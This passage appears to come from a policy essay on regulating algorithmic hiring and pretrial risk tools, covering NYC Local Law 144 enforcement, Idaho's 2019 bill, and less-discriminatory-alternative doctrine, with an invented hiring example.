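In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The vendor article *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible ones.

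Most of these faults would also weaken a law that judged tools by their outcomes. Outsiders could find them here because the measure is simple. To judge outcomes, they would also need to know how rejected applicants would have performed, how much rejection harmed them, and how to weigh that harm against the employer's gains. Even the Seattle trial of transit cards left the size of the benefit uncertain, and a regulator can't run a larger trial for every hiring tool in a city.

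### Idaho's equal-error bill

As first drafted, Idaho's House Bill 118 of 2019 would have banned any tool that predicts whether defendants will miss court or reoffend before trial, unless tests had first shown that its error rates were equal for legally protected groups and everyone else.

Courts would have struggled to check whether counties complied, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Counties would also have had few good ways to comply, since using a different cut-off for each race would invite a constitutional challenge and making the scores less accurate would lead to worse decisions.

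Legislators dropped the requirement and passed a version that opens the data and documents behind these tools to public inspection and bars their makers from withholding this material as trade secrets. Under this law, an auditor can examine error rates, calibration or the choice of outcome, and a county's use of the tool doesn't depend on any single figure.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

The third step of a disparate-impact claim comes closer to the outcome-focused approach because it compares policies on two goals. A less discriminatory alternative serves the employer's purpose equally well and has a smaller effect on the disadvantaged group.

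In an invented example, an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups and wants to hire 60 people. All three methods below cost the same.

| Method | Hired from groups A and B | Impact ratio for B | Hires who do the job well |
|---|---|---|---|
| General aptitude test | 40 and 20 | 0.50 | 48 |
| Sample of the actual work | 34 and 26 | 0.76 | 48 |
| Lottery among applicants with basic skills | 30 and 30 | 1.00 | 42 |

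The work sample is a less discriminatory alternative to the aptitude test because the employer gets as many good workers and hires six more people from group B. Only someone who preferred a larger gap would object. The aptitude test is below the Pareto frontier for anyone who values both good workers and a smaller gap. The work sample still fails the four-fifths rule, but the law doesn't require the employer to switch to the lottery, which would give it six fewer good workers.

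An agency with a utility function could choose between the work sample and the lottery. The legal test can't settle that choice, because it has no weight for trading one goal against the other. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, even a small loss counts, so the employer could keep the aptitude test if the work sample cost $50 more per applicant. The employer would also win if the two sides could reasonably disagree about the cost.

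The result also depends on who defines the purpose. A care-management algorithm that predicts illness instead of cost counts as a less discriminatory alternative if the programme exists to treat illness, but not if it exists to save money. The Office of Legal Counsel would give employers wide freedom to define their own goals.

Workers have to find a fairer alternative, though the employer usually holds the data and the model. An employer can search more easily, but if it tries 1,000 models on the same records, some will look fairer and equally accurate by luck, so it needs to check the model it chooses on new data. An auditor who wants a good result can exploit the same luck, a practice that Gerchick and colleagues call "discrimination-hacking".

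Employers also face a legal risk if they search for a less discriminatory model. Refusing one that is equally effective can count as evidence of discrimination, but choosing a model to change the racial balance might also count as discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June opinion has made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for bias.

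In *Ricci*, New Haven discarded the results of an exam after firefighters had taken it. The Court said employers may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A developer who compares models before anyone applies seems closer to an employer designing a test than to New Haven, but the Supreme Court has not applied this distinction to an algorithm.
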